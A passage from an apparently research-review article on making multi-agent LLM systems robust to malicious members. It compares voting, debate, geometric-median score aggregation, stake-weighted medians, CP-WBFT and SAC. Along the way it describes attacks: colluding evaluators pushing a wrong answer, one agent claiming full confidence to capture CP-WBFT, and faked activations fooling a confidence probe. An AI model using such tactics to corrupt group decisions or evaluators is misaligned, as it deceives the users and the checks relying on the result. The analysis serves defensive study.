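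The comparison with the evaluators is even less favourable. If o3 is right 86% of the time, it should get about 79 to 93 of 100 random questions right. Asking o3 once would probably have given a better result than having it score weaker models' answers.

The design shouldn't rely on one model, because that agent might be malicious. Instead, all the evaluators could answer the question themselves and vote on the result. With eight evaluators, this would take eight model calls, compared with 17 for nine workers and eight evaluators. It would also remove the long scoring prompts.

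Separate workers make more sense when they have documents or tools that the evaluators lack, or when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. For example, a proof that took many attempts to find may take one careful reading to check. A multiple-choice exam that the evaluators could pass by themselves does not test the advantage of having separate workers.

### Counting the workers' answers

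Jo and Park told their workers to end with the letter of the chosen option, so they could have counted the letters and returned the most common one without any further model calls. They don't report a result for this plain vote.

A plain vote differs from both of the other rules because nobody proposes an answer for approval or judges an answer's quality. On questions with ten options, a letter can win without a majority, because wrong answers often spread over several letters. If four of nine workers answer C and the other five choose five different letters, C wins.

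The published figures give a rough idea of how a plain vote would have scored. If the ranking had placed every correct answer above every wrong one, at least five of the nine workers would have been right whenever the fifth-best answer was correct. That happened on 50 questions, so a plain vote would have scored at least 50. On 14 more questions, the fourth-best answer was correct but the fifth-best wasn't, so exactly four workers would have been right. The vote would have lost on these only if all five wrong workers chose the same letter, and tied if four of them did. It would therefore have scored around 64, plus any questions on which three or fewer correct workers were enough. The evaluators' ranking was not perfect, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

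Malicious workers can damage a plain vote more directly than they can damage the best-of-all rule. If f malicious workers all choose the same wrong letter, the correct letter wins only if

c > w + f,

where c is the number of honest workers that are right and w is the number that made the same mistake the attackers chose. Suppose two of nine workers are malicious and four of the seven honest ones answer C. If the other three honest workers all choose different letters, C wins by four votes to three at worst. If two of them chose the attackers' letter, the result is a tie. The best-of-all rule avoids this problem because it doesn't count the workers' answers.

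On the other hand, a plain vote has no evaluators to corrupt and needs little coordination. Jo and Park assume the user is honest, so the workers could send their letters straight to the user, who counts them. A worker gains nothing by sending different letters to different agents, because only the letter that reaches the user counts. The agents need to agree among themselves only if they must act on the result together or record it on a blockchain.

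### Research on voting and debate

Researchers who study debate between LLM agents have compared it with plain voting more thoroughly. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the standard procedure as rounds of discussion followed by a majority vote, so any improvement over a single agent could come from the vote rather than the discussion.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by counting the agents' answers before any discussion. Five copies of one model answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and other subjects. In some variants all the agents read one another's answers, in others each agent read only some of them, and in a third kind a central agent combined the answers and wrote the updated one in each round. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was:

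| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate with a central agent | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Best debate without a central agent | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Plain vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The plain vote had the highest average for both models and used fewer model calls than any form of debate. For Qwen, the lead comes from arithmetic, where the vote got 99% right and the debate with the best overall average got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote and that debate are practically equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote is still about two points ahead when arithmetic is excluded.

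The variants with a central agent did worse than a single agent on average, which is some evidence against letting one weak model rewrite the group's answer. This evidence applies less to WBFT, in which followers can reject what the leader wrote, and none of the agents in these tests was malicious.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model of the agents. Each agent assigns a degree of belief to each possible answer and picks its reply at random in proportion to these beliefs. If the correct answer is even slightly more likely than any other, a vote among many independent agents is much more likely to select it than a single agent is. For example, if nine independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a question with two options, the majority is right 73% of the time. If the agents favour a wrong answer, the vote makes that answer more likely instead.

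In the same model, an agent that reads its neighbours' answers adds them to its own beliefs as evidence. Those answers are right or wrong in the same proportions as the beliefs that produced them. An agent may therefore move towards or away from the correct answer, but its expected belief in that answer does not change, which makes the process a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents also stayed nearly flat from round to round.

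This explanation assumes that agents count the answers they read without recognising which has the better reasoning. That may be reasonable for five copies of one model, but it doesn't fit Ruan and colleagues' test, in which Llama 3.1-8B improved greatly after reading DeepSeek-R1's work. Choi and colleagues also tried agents with different assigned roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On professional medicine questions, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, while on grade-school mathematics the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%. These agents still shared one underlying model, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a mixture of models like Jo and Park's.

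In work from 2026, debate sometimes scores higher than a vote. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) compares a plain vote with a new form of debate that selects a diverse set of messages for the agents to read. The debate method scored higher in eight of the paper's twelve comparisons and the vote in four. The largest lead was 6.5 points for debate and 7.4 for the vote. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that debate takes a lot of computation and that agents can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) treats a vote without discussion as an important baseline for debate. The same baseline suits DecentLLMs, which also uses extra model calls to improve on a set of independent answers.

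A system can also weight votes by confidence. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison of three voting methods: counting all votes equally, weighting them by the agents' stated confidence, and weighting them by that confidence after correcting for overconfidence. The third method did slightly better than the others. However, a malicious agent can claim full confidence in a wrong answer, so this gain is hard to keep under attack.

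### Answers that cannot be counted

A plain vote requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for option letters, and for most numbers once a program has converted equivalent forms such as "0.5" and "1/2" to a common one. It is harder for summaries, plans and explanations, because seven workers may write seven different texts, and each text would then get one vote.

Choi and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their tests to summaries of news articles. They could not use the majority vote, so they reported how the best agent's summary scored in each round of debate. The scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, hardly changed with more debate. This result is of little help in deciding how a group should choose among its summaries, because normally there is no human-written summary to compare them with.

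One possible solution is to group answers by meaning and count the answers in each group. Choi and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the texts are, or how much their chains of reasoning overlap. This could work for a short factual answer that the workers phrase in different ways. In a long report, however, a malicious worker could copy most of an honest answer and change one important number. A program that compares overall similarity might then count the false version as a vote for the true one.

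Both the approval rule and the best-of-all rule can handle such texts, because a model reads them and judges their quality. Under the approval rule, each follower compares only two texts, but the group may settle on the fourth- or fifth-best. The best-of-all rule covers every text, so it can select a good answer that only one worker wrote. This is an advantage for open-ended work, but Jo and Park's multiple-choice test could not measure it.

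That advantage depends on the evaluators' judgement. In one example from Jo and Park, the evaluators picked a correct answer but ranked a wrong one above several other correct ones. A group can check such rankings against a simple count of the answers when they are option letters, but for open-ended answers it has only the evaluators' scores, which malicious evaluators can falsify.

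## Combining scores when some evaluators are malicious

DecentLLMs takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores, which gives a malicious minority less influence than an average would. How well this works depends on how closely the honest evaluators agree and which answer the malicious ones support.

### From the average to the geometric median

Suppose five evaluators score an answer on two criteria, accuracy and logic, from 0 to 20 each. Four are honest and give it (18, 18), (16, 17), (17, 15) and (18, 16), so their totals are 36, 33, 32 and 34 out of 40. The fifth is malicious and gives it (0, 0), which lowers the average total from 33.75 to 27. One evaluator out of n can move the average by at most 1/n of the scale, which is 8 points here, but could move it by any amount if scores had no limits.

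The median is the middle value once the scores are in order. For the totals 0, 32, 33, 34 and 36, it is 33. A malicious evaluator can change which honest score ends up in the middle, but as long as most evaluators are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest scores.

Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of scores an attacker must control to move the result without limit. The breakdown point is 1/n for the average of n scores, because one score is enough, and about one half for the median.

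The ordinary median needs values that can be put in order, and pairs of scores have no natural order. The geometric median needs no such order, because it treats each evaluator's scores as a point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Its breakdown point is also about one half, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove in *RoPoLL*. In effect, every evaluator pulls the result towards its own point with the same strength, however far away that point is, so exaggerating a false score doesn't make the pull stronger. With an average, the pull grows with the distance.

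There is no general formula for the geometric median, so programs approximate it. Weiszfeld's algorithm, which DecentLLMs uses, works as follows for the five evaluators:

1. Start from the average, (13.8, 13.2).
2. Measure the distance from this estimate to each evaluator's point, and give each point a weight of one divided by its distance. The false point (0, 0) is 19.1 away and gets just under 6% of the total weight. In the average it had 20%.
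3. Calculate the weighted average of the points. The new estimate is (16.2, 15.4).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate hardly moves. In the second pass the false point has less than 2% of the weight, and the estimate eventually settles near (17.0, 15.9).

If an estimate lands on one of the points, its distance to that point is zero and step 2 fails. Acharya and colleagues avoid this by setting a small minimum distance.

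### How far false scores can move it

Suppose f of the n evaluators are malicious and all the honest points lie within a distance r of some point z. Let D be the distance between z and the geometric median. The largest possible D follows from comparing the summed distances at the two locations:

1. An honest point is at most r away from z and at least D − r away from the geometric median. Moving from z to the geometric median therefore adds at least D − 2r to the distance for each of the n − f honest points.
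2. The same move can shorten the distance to a malicious point by at most D, because the two locations are only D apart.
3. The geometric median has the smallest summed distance, so the move can't increase the sum. Hence (n − f)(D − 2r) − fD ≤ 0.
4. Rearranging gives D ≤ 2(n − f)r / (n − 2f).

Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proves this bound for a very general notion of distance. For ordinary straight-line distance he proves a tighter one, (n − f)r / √(n(n − 2f)). The difference is large when almost half of the evaluators are malicious:

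| Malicious evaluators | All evaluators | General bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.3r | 1.01r |
| 6 | 14 | 8r | 1.51r |
| 7 | 15 | 16r | 2.07r |

Both bounds are multiples of r, so the protection depends on how closely the honest evaluators agree. If they give identical scores, r is zero and a malicious minority can't move the result. If they disagree widely, even a small multiple of r may be enough to change which answer wins.

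### One question in detail

Jo and Park publish all the scores for one question, with ten answers, eight honest evaluators and one malicious evaluator. The malicious evaluator gives 100 to worker 9, which is also malicious, and 0 to every other worker. In the following table, the last column is taken from Jo and Park, and the averages are calculated from their published scores.

| Worker | Answer | Range of honest scores | Honest average | Average of all nine | Geometric median |
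|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | correct | 66–100 | 88.8 | 78.9 | 88.2 |
| 6 | correct | 66–100 | 86.4 | 76.8 | 84.5 |
| 1 | correct | 52–100 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| 8 | wrong | 49–100 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 83.0 |
| 2 | correct | 60–100 | 81.4 | 72.3 | 80.4 |
| 3 | correct | 19–100 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| 0 | wrong | 21–75 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| 4 | wrong | 27–50 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 43.5 |
| 5 | wrong | 17–94 | 51.5 | 45.8 | 42.0 |
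| 9 (malicious) | wrong | 0–39 | 22.6 | 31.2 | 28.5 |

The geometric median keeps worker 7's score within a point of its honest average, while the plain average lowers it by almost ten points. But both methods rank worker 7 first and worker 9 last. The false zeros reduce every other worker's average by the same proportion, so those workers stay in the same order. The plain average ranks worker 8's wrong answer one place lower than the geometric median does.

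### Adding malicious evaluators

Jo and Park then kept the eight honest evaluators and raised the number of malicious ones step by step to seven. DecentLLMs returned a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators. With seven, it returned the malicious worker's answer.

They don't compare the geometric median with simpler methods, but their published scores allow a comparison with the plain average. The honest evaluators give worker 7 a total of 710 points and worker 9 a total of 181. Each malicious evaluator adds 100 points for worker 9 and none for worker 7, so worker 9 still loses with five malicious evaluators (681 points) but wins with six (781). The plain average would have failed with six malicious evaluators, only one fewer than it takes to defeat the geometric median.

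A group could also add up each evaluator's five scores and take the ordinary median of these totals. The table compares the two methods with what DecentLLMs returned:

| Malicious evaluators | Plain average, worker 7 | Plain average, worker 9 | Median of totals, worker 7 | Median of totals, worker 9 | DecentLLMs' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 84 | 34 | correct |
| 5 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 82 | 38 | correct |
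| 6 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 74 | 38.5 | correct |
| 7 | 47.3 | 58.7 | 66 | 39 | wrong |

With seven malicious evaluators, worker 7's correct answer still has a median total of 66, against 39 for worker 9's wrong one. The malicious evaluators have pushed worker 7's median down to its lowest honest score and worker 9's up to its highest honest score, but this isn't enough to reverse their order. Worker 6 ties with worker 7 at 66, but its answer is also correct, so either could be chosen. This is only one question, and on another the honest scores for correct and wrong answers might overlap.

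### Why seven can defeat eight

Jo and Park explain the failure by a theoretical limit of six, but they state the limit in three ways. The strict formula in their assumptions allows five malicious evaluators out of 14 and six out of 15. Their formula for the geometric median allows six out of 14 and seven out of 15, which is more than Krum and Bulyan, two rules from distributed machine learning, would tolerate (six and three out of 15). The caption to the test says the number of malicious evaluators must be less than half the total, with the half rounded down, which allows six in both cases and is the only version that matches the outcome.

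Seven malicious evaluators out of 15 is below the breakdown point of the geometric median, but this only means that they can't move the result without limit. Nobody can do that on a scale from 0 to 100 anyway, and a much smaller shift may be enough to make the wrong answer win.

The more likely explanation is that the honest evaluators disagreed about the individual criteria. Seven malicious evaluators that give identical scores pull the geometric median towards the same point with a combined strength of seven, but eight honest evaluators have a combined strength of eight only if they all pull in the same direction. They do on a single scale, because every honest score lies on the same side of a false zero. With five criteria, one evaluator may find an answer factual but illogical while another finds the opposite, so their pulls partly cancel out. If each honest pull is 29 degrees away from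 their common direction, their combined strength is only about seven, and the geometric median lands exactly on the false scores.

A smaller example with two criteria shows the effect. Two honest evaluators give an answer (20, 0), another two give it (0, 20), and three malicious ones give it (0, 0). The honest scores pull the geometric median away from (0, 0) with a strength of two along each criterion, which combines to √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. This is less than the malicious scores' pull of three, so the geometric median is (0, 0). The median of the seven totals is 20, which is the total every honest evaluator gave. Acharya and colleagues construct a similar case, with all the false points in one place, to show that the geometric median can be as far off as Minsker's tighter bound allows.

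Jo and Park publish only the totals, so we can't confirm that this happened in their test, but the tighter bound is consistent with the result. With five criteria, an error of r in distance can change a total by up to √5 × r. If the honest scores were as close together as the published totals permit, six malicious evaluators could shift worker 7's total by up to 26 points and worker 9's by up to 29, or 55 together. The midpoints of the two workers' honest ranges are 63.5 points apart, so worker 7 would stay ahead. Seven could shift the totals by up to 75 points together, so the bound would no longer guarantee the right order. The real scores were probably more spread out, so the guarantee might fail with fewer malicious evaluators.

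The median of totals therefore looks like the better method for choosing an answer. To rank the answers, DecentLLMs has to reduce the five scores to one number anyway. Calculating each evaluator's total first prevents disagreement about individual criteria from weakening the honest majority.

### Supporting a more plausible wrong answer

The malicious evaluators in this test support the answer the honest ones rate lowest. Worker 8 also gave a wrong answer, but the honest evaluators scored it at 80 on average. If the one malicious evaluator in the original example had given 100 to worker 8 and 0 to the rest, worker 8 would have won under both simpler methods. Its average would have been 82.6, compared with 78.9 for worker 7, and its median total would have been 85, compared with 84 for workers 6 and 7.

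So one malicious evaluator out of nine would have been enough. The published totals don't show whether the geometric median would have failed too. But two honest evaluators also gave worker 8 the full 100 points, so another 100 would not have stood out.

Jo and Park acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the geometric median can be open to manipulation when honest scores vary widely. This didn't happen in their case, they say, because the malicious answers contained advertisements and altered numbers that made them easy to recognise. For less obvious cases, they suggest that evaluators could debate to reduce the differences between their scores. This would require more model calls and give malicious evaluators a chance to influence honest ones.

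### RoPoLL's model and theorem

Acharya and colleagues at Amazon Web Services studied the geometric median on far more data. They started from PoLL, a 2024 method that averages the scores a panel of language models gives an answer. Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the average with the geometric median.

In their model, each answer has a true score on each of d criteria. Evaluator i returns the true scores plus some random noise with probability 1 − αᵢ, and any scores at all with probability αᵢ. The noise is zero on average, and large errors are very rare. If μᵢ is the average of evaluator i's false scores and y is the true score, the plain average of N evaluators is off by

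(1/N) × Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

Adding evaluators makes random noise cancel out, but it doesn't remove the error caused by false scores unless their share also falls. If the scale has no limits, a single malicious evaluator can make the error arbitrarily large.

Honest evaluators can also produce false scores. Acharya and colleagues' software recorded zeros when it couldn't read a model's malformed output. Across 13 models, this happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed in 33% of cases. These zeros have the same effect as zeros from a malicious evaluator.

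The main theorem combines Minsker's tighter bound with an estimate of how far the honest scores are likely to spread. Let α be the average of the αᵢ, which must be less than one half, and let β be a safety margin between 0 and 1/2 − α. Then the geometric median is within

ρ × (1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β)

of the true scores with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2). The radius ρ plays the part of r. It grows in proportion to the noise and, roughly, to the square root of the number of criteria.

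This guarantee is very weak for panels of a realistic size. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, it holds with a probability of at least 6% for three evaluators and 16% for nine. Reaching 95% would take 150 evaluators. The theorem gives only a minimum, so the geometric median may do much better in practice, but experiments are needed to show that for a small panel.

The bound also doesn't shrink as the panel grows. Acharya and colleagues' conference abstract still claims that it does, but their full paper says that earlier result is incorrect. A second theorem shows that every possible method leaves some error proportional to α/(1 − α), however many evaluators there are. Adding evaluators won't remove this error if the share of false scores stays the same, so an operator has to reduce that share.

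### RoPoLL's experiments

Acharya and colleagues used 13 open models with 4 to 675 billion parameters and three benchmarks that provide reference scores from people or GPT-4. They formed panels of three models and replaced 0% to 50% of the individual evaluations with false ones. They measured the root-mean-square error, a typical gap between the combined scores and the reference scores.

The geometric median's largest improvement over the average was against false scores far outside the scale. On the benchmark HelpSteer 2, with 40% of the evaluations replaced, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. But HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so a result that is off by 9.2 is also useless. Rejecting scores outside the scale would prevent this attack, and DecentLLMs could do this because its criteria have fixed limits.

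A more realistic attack randomly set each criterion's score to its lowest or highest value. With 30% of evaluations replaced, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Mistral-Large-3, a single model with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55, but Acharya and colleagues had replaced 30% of its evaluations too. The comparison therefore shows that three evaluators withstand false scores better than one, but it does not show whether small models are better judges than a large one.

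In two other attacks, the malicious evaluators either gave only zeros or reversed the true scores. These attacks are the closest to what Jo and Park's malicious evaluators do to honest workers, and under them the geometric median and the average differed by at most 0.3. The difference may be small partly because of the panel size. When 30% of evaluators are malicious, at least two of the three on a panel give false scores on about 22% of the answers, and no median is reliable when most of the scores are false.

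When there were no false scores, the geometric median was typically 0.9% less accurate than the average, and at most 6.4% less accurate. This loss is small given the protection the method provides. Taking a separate median for each criterion worked about as well as the geometric median in every attack except the one with random extremes. In that attack, each false score looks plausible on its own criterion, but the combination is far from the honest points.

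These experiments measure how accurate the combined scores are, but DecentLLMs needs the right answer to rank first. A group can get every score slightly wrong and still choose correctly, or make one small error that reverses the top two answers. The false scores in the experiments were also independent of one another, whereas Jo and Park's malicious evaluators cooperate to support one answer.

### Weighting evaluators by what they own

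Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants for running AI models. Its "miners" do the work and its "validators" score it, much like the workers and evaluators in DecentLLMs. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), 41% of newly created tokens go to miners and another 41% to validators. Bittensor combines the validators' scores to divide up these payments, whereas DecentLLMs combines its evaluators' scores to choose a reply.

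Bittensor takes the median of validators' scores for each miner, weighting each score by the validator's stake (the tokens behind it). The network then reduces any score above the median to the median. The threshold for the median is half of the stake, according to a summary of Bittensor's documentation in *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (2026). Suppose five validators each hold 20% of the stake. Four give a miner a score of 0.1, and the fifth, which is colluding with the miner, gives it 0.9. The median is 0.1, so the network cuts the fifth validator's score to 0.1.

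*Bittensor Protocol* states that this design resists collusion by validators with up to half of the stake. An honest majority here means a majority of the tokens, so an attacker can't gain influence by creating many validators with little stake, as they could if every validator had an equal say. But if one of five validators has 60% of the stake, it sets the median alone, even if the other four are honest.

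Validators also earn less when their scores differ from the consensus. The penalty discourages false scores, but it may also discourage a validator from giving a high score to a good answer that the others have failed to recognise.

### Honest evaluators that make the same mistakes

All these methods assume that the honest evaluators are roughly right, but in Jo and Park's example they often aren't. Worker 8's wrong answer ranks above worker 2's correct one, and worker 3's correct answer gets only 55.6. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave its highest score to worker 8, so it would have chosen a wrong answer if it had been the only evaluator. Three other evaluators gave their highest score to both a wrong answer and at least one correct one. For example, o3 gave 84 points to both worker 6's correct answer and worker 5's wrong one. Jo and Park name the reliability of the scores as an important problem for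 future work.

Language models tend to be wrong on the same questions, so a large group of evaluators corrects mistakes less reliably than it would if the mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known link. More accurate models tended to have more errors in common, so choosing more accurate evaluators may make a panel's errors less independent.

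Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on panels of evaluators. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. To express how much independent information a panel of k evaluators provides, Kohli uses

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

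where φ is the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. If φ is 0, the result is k, and if φ is 1, the result is one. In this test φ was 0.391, so the nine evaluators were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

The panel of nine evaluators was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items. Independent evaluators with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. No method of combining their labels could have corrected these 51 errors, even though none of the evaluators was malicious.

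Some of these disagreements with the human majority may not be real errors, because many items were ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole effect, since the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent evaluators on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. By the same measure, ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where evaluators choose the better of two answers, a task closer to what DecentLLMs' evaluators do. The nine models were equivalent to two independent ones. At the correlation found there, 0.44, the eight honest evaluators in Jo and Park's example would also be equivalent to about two. The comparison is reasonable because three of those eight, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, were also in Kohli's panel. Acharya and colleagues found similar overlap, with average correlations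 between models' scores of 0.49 to 0.71. They estimate that their panels of three provided about 1.5 independent evaluations.

Using models from different developers helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers, made the most similar errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel's worth fell to 1.93, because the best models failed on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped either. The most successful stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent evaluators.

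The best single evaluator was about as accurate as the panel on one of the four datasets and more accurate on the other three. On RewardBench it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the panel. An operator would need test questions with known answers to find out which evaluator is best. Even so, security is a stronger reason than accuracy to use several evaluators.

Shared errors also make attacks easier. The limit of fewer than half malicious evaluators depends on every honest evaluator supporting the right answer. If three of eight honest evaluators make the same mistake, two malicious evaluators can join them and tie the five that are right. The text of an answer can also mislead several honest evaluators at once, so an attacker may be able to influence many of the scores without controlling any evaluators.

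Replacing the evaluators' scores with a vote among models doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that some model had given.

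## Leaderless agreement by exchange between peers

A group can also work without a leader or separate evaluators. Every agent answers the question, reads the answers of the agents it is connected to (its neighbours) and may then change its own. The hard part is deciding which neighbours to believe. In CP-WBFT this depends on how confident each agent is in its own answer, while in SAC each agent judges its neighbours' answers for itself.

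### CP-WBFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, introduced CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance). Despite the name, it has little in common with WBFT, since no agent leads and nobody votes on a proposal. It works in three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question, and its answer gets a confidence between 0 and 1.
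2. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
3. For every answer that remains, a program averages the confidence of the agents that support it. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

Step 3 can favour a small minority. If three agents support C with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one supports B with 0.85, B wins because C's average confidence is 0.8.

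Zheng and colleagues measure confidence in two ways. In the prompt version, they ask the model to state its confidence. In the hidden version, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations while it writes the answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They trained this classifier on questions with known answers. For the two Llama models they used, it was right about 84% to 85% of the time on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K). The hidden version needs access to the model's activations, so it doesn't work with commercial models that users can only reach over the internet.

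### Why position matters in a star network

Before designing CP-WBFT, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in which seven agents exchanged answers without stating their confidence. One agent used GPT-4o-mini and counted as honest, while the other six used the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and counted as malicious. The agents answered arithmetic problems and questions from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. A good model answers these instead of refusing.

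One of the networks was a star, in which a central agent is connected to all the others and the others (the leaves) are connected only to the centre. Zheng and colleagues compare a star whose centre is malicious with one whose leaves are. As six of the seven agents are malicious in both cases, the only difference is where the one honest agent sits:

| Test | Honest agent | Agents right before | Agents right after | Questions the group got right |
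|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | centre | 34.29% | 94.29% | 9 of 10 |
| XSTest | leaf | 22.86% | 34.29% | 1 of 10 |
| GSM8K | centre | 64.29% | 87.14% | 9 of 10 |
| GSM8K | leaf | 71.43% | 74.29% | 8 of 10 |

An honest centre can show its answer to all six leaves, but an honest leaf's answer reaches the other leaves only if the centre passes it on. This difference has a very large effect on XSTest. On arithmetic, the groups got almost the same number of questions right, probably because the weaker model could solve most of the problems without help.

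In the later tests of CP-WBFT's hidden version, how far a correct answer spread depended on how the agents were connected and where the honest agent sat. Before the exchange, exactly one of the seven agents was right on each question. With the honest agent at a leaf, 28.57% of the agents, or two in seven, were right after the exchange, which is consistent with the centre adopting the honest agent's answer. In a chain, three in seven were right, which is consistent with the neighbours on either side adopting it. With the honest agent at the centre, or with every agent connected to every other, all seven ended up right.

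The group's answer was still correct on every question in all of these networks. Step 3 compares the final answers of all seven agents, so it found the correct one even when only two agents held it. But in a star, the leaves would have to send their answers and confidences through the centre for this comparison, and a malicious centre could change them.

A star is therefore not really leaderless, because every exchange depends on the agent at the centre. If that agent stays silent, the leaves can't communicate.

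### The claim of six malicious agents in seven

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works with six malicious agents out of seven (85.7%), far beyond the one-third limit. They tested it on ten questions per task, which they chose because strong models answered them well and weak models badly. A further test with 14 malicious agents out of 15 also used ten questions per task.

The agents labelled malicious were again mostly weaker models. In the prompt version they were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the same instructions as the honest agent and reported their confidence in the same way. On arithmetic, with every agent connected to every other, 70% of the agents were right before they exchanged anything, an average of 4.9 out of seven. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right 65% of the time. A plain vote would probably have done well on these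 questions too.

The weaker model did much worse on XSTest, and so did the prompt version of CP-WBFT. The group got two to four of the ten questions right, depending on the network. On a set of common-sense questions, it got five to seven right.

The hidden version got all ten questions right in every task and network, although six of the seven agents started with a wrong answer. Those six ran Llama 3, and the honest agent ran Llama 3.1. The six used the same random seed and little or no randomness, so they probably gave nearly identical answers with nearly identical confidence. Each question was then effectively one comparison between two models, in which the classifier had to give Llama 3.1 the higher confidence.

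None of the six tried to deceive the classifier. A malicious agent that runs on its owner's computer could send any activations, including ones copied from a confident, correct answer. An operator that runs all the models can avoid this problem by reading the activations directly. But then the operator controls part of what every agent reports, and an agent that can't lie about its confidence is less dangerous than the Byzantine agents of the classical theory.

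### Why the one-third limit still stands

All seven agents in these tests followed the protocol, so they were all honest in the theory's sense, though one was better than the rest. The results are evidence that one strong model can correct several weak ones, but they provide little evidence about resistance to agents that lie.

Surviving real attackers would not have refuted the limit either. The limit covers what a protocol can guarantee against the most damaging Byzantine behaviour, so a protocol can still survive a weaker attack by more agents than the limit allows. Anand and Pappas observed this in their number game, where 15 honest agents can in theory tolerate at most seven malicious ones. Their filter kept working with more than seven because the attackers only pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes.

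Zheng and colleagues also evaluate CP-WBFT by how often the answer is correct, whereas the one-third limit is about whether all honest agents decide the same thing. With the honest agent at a leaf of the star, five of the seven agents still held a wrong answer at the end. The program that carried out step 3 produced a single result for the group, but the agents had not agreed on it.

A single malicious agent can defeat the prompt version. Suppose all seven agents from the introduction are connected and none of the honest ones reports a confidence above 0.95. Agent 6 answers B and claims a confidence of 1. In step 2, every honest agent sees that agent 6 is more confident than itself and adopts B. Agent 6 therefore controls the result, even though one malicious agent in seven is well within the one-third limit.

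### SAC

Lee, Yun and colleagues designed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) so that no agent has to trust another's stated confidence. Their paper, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, describes the following steps:

1. Each agent writes an answer, and its own model scores that answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer with its own model, which has to solve the problem independently before judging.
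4. It looks at the neighbours whose answers scored lower than its own and drops the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are no more than F.
5. Its model reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the operator expects a reliable agent to have.

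Suppose agent 1 scores its own answer, C, at 0.8 and the C answers of agents 2 and 3 at 0.9 and 0.85. It scores agent 6's B at 0.5, agent 4's B at 0.4, agent 5's D at 0.3 and agent 7's B at 0.2. If F is three, agent 1 drops the answers of agents 7, 5 and 4. Agent 6's wrong answer remains, but the model also receives its low score.

Lee and colleagues use "Byzantine" more broadly than the classical theory does. They include "faulty" agents, which are honest but give wrong answers, because a neighbour can't tell them from malicious ones. F therefore has to cover both kinds. In this example, agents 4 and 5 are wrong by mistake and agents 6 and 7 on purpose, so F would have to be four.

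### How connected the agents have to be

An agent that drops F neighbours has none left to learn from if it started with F or fewer. The group can also split into parts that take in little information from each other. To prevent both problems, Lee and colleagues require a network that is (F + 1)-robust.

A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group.

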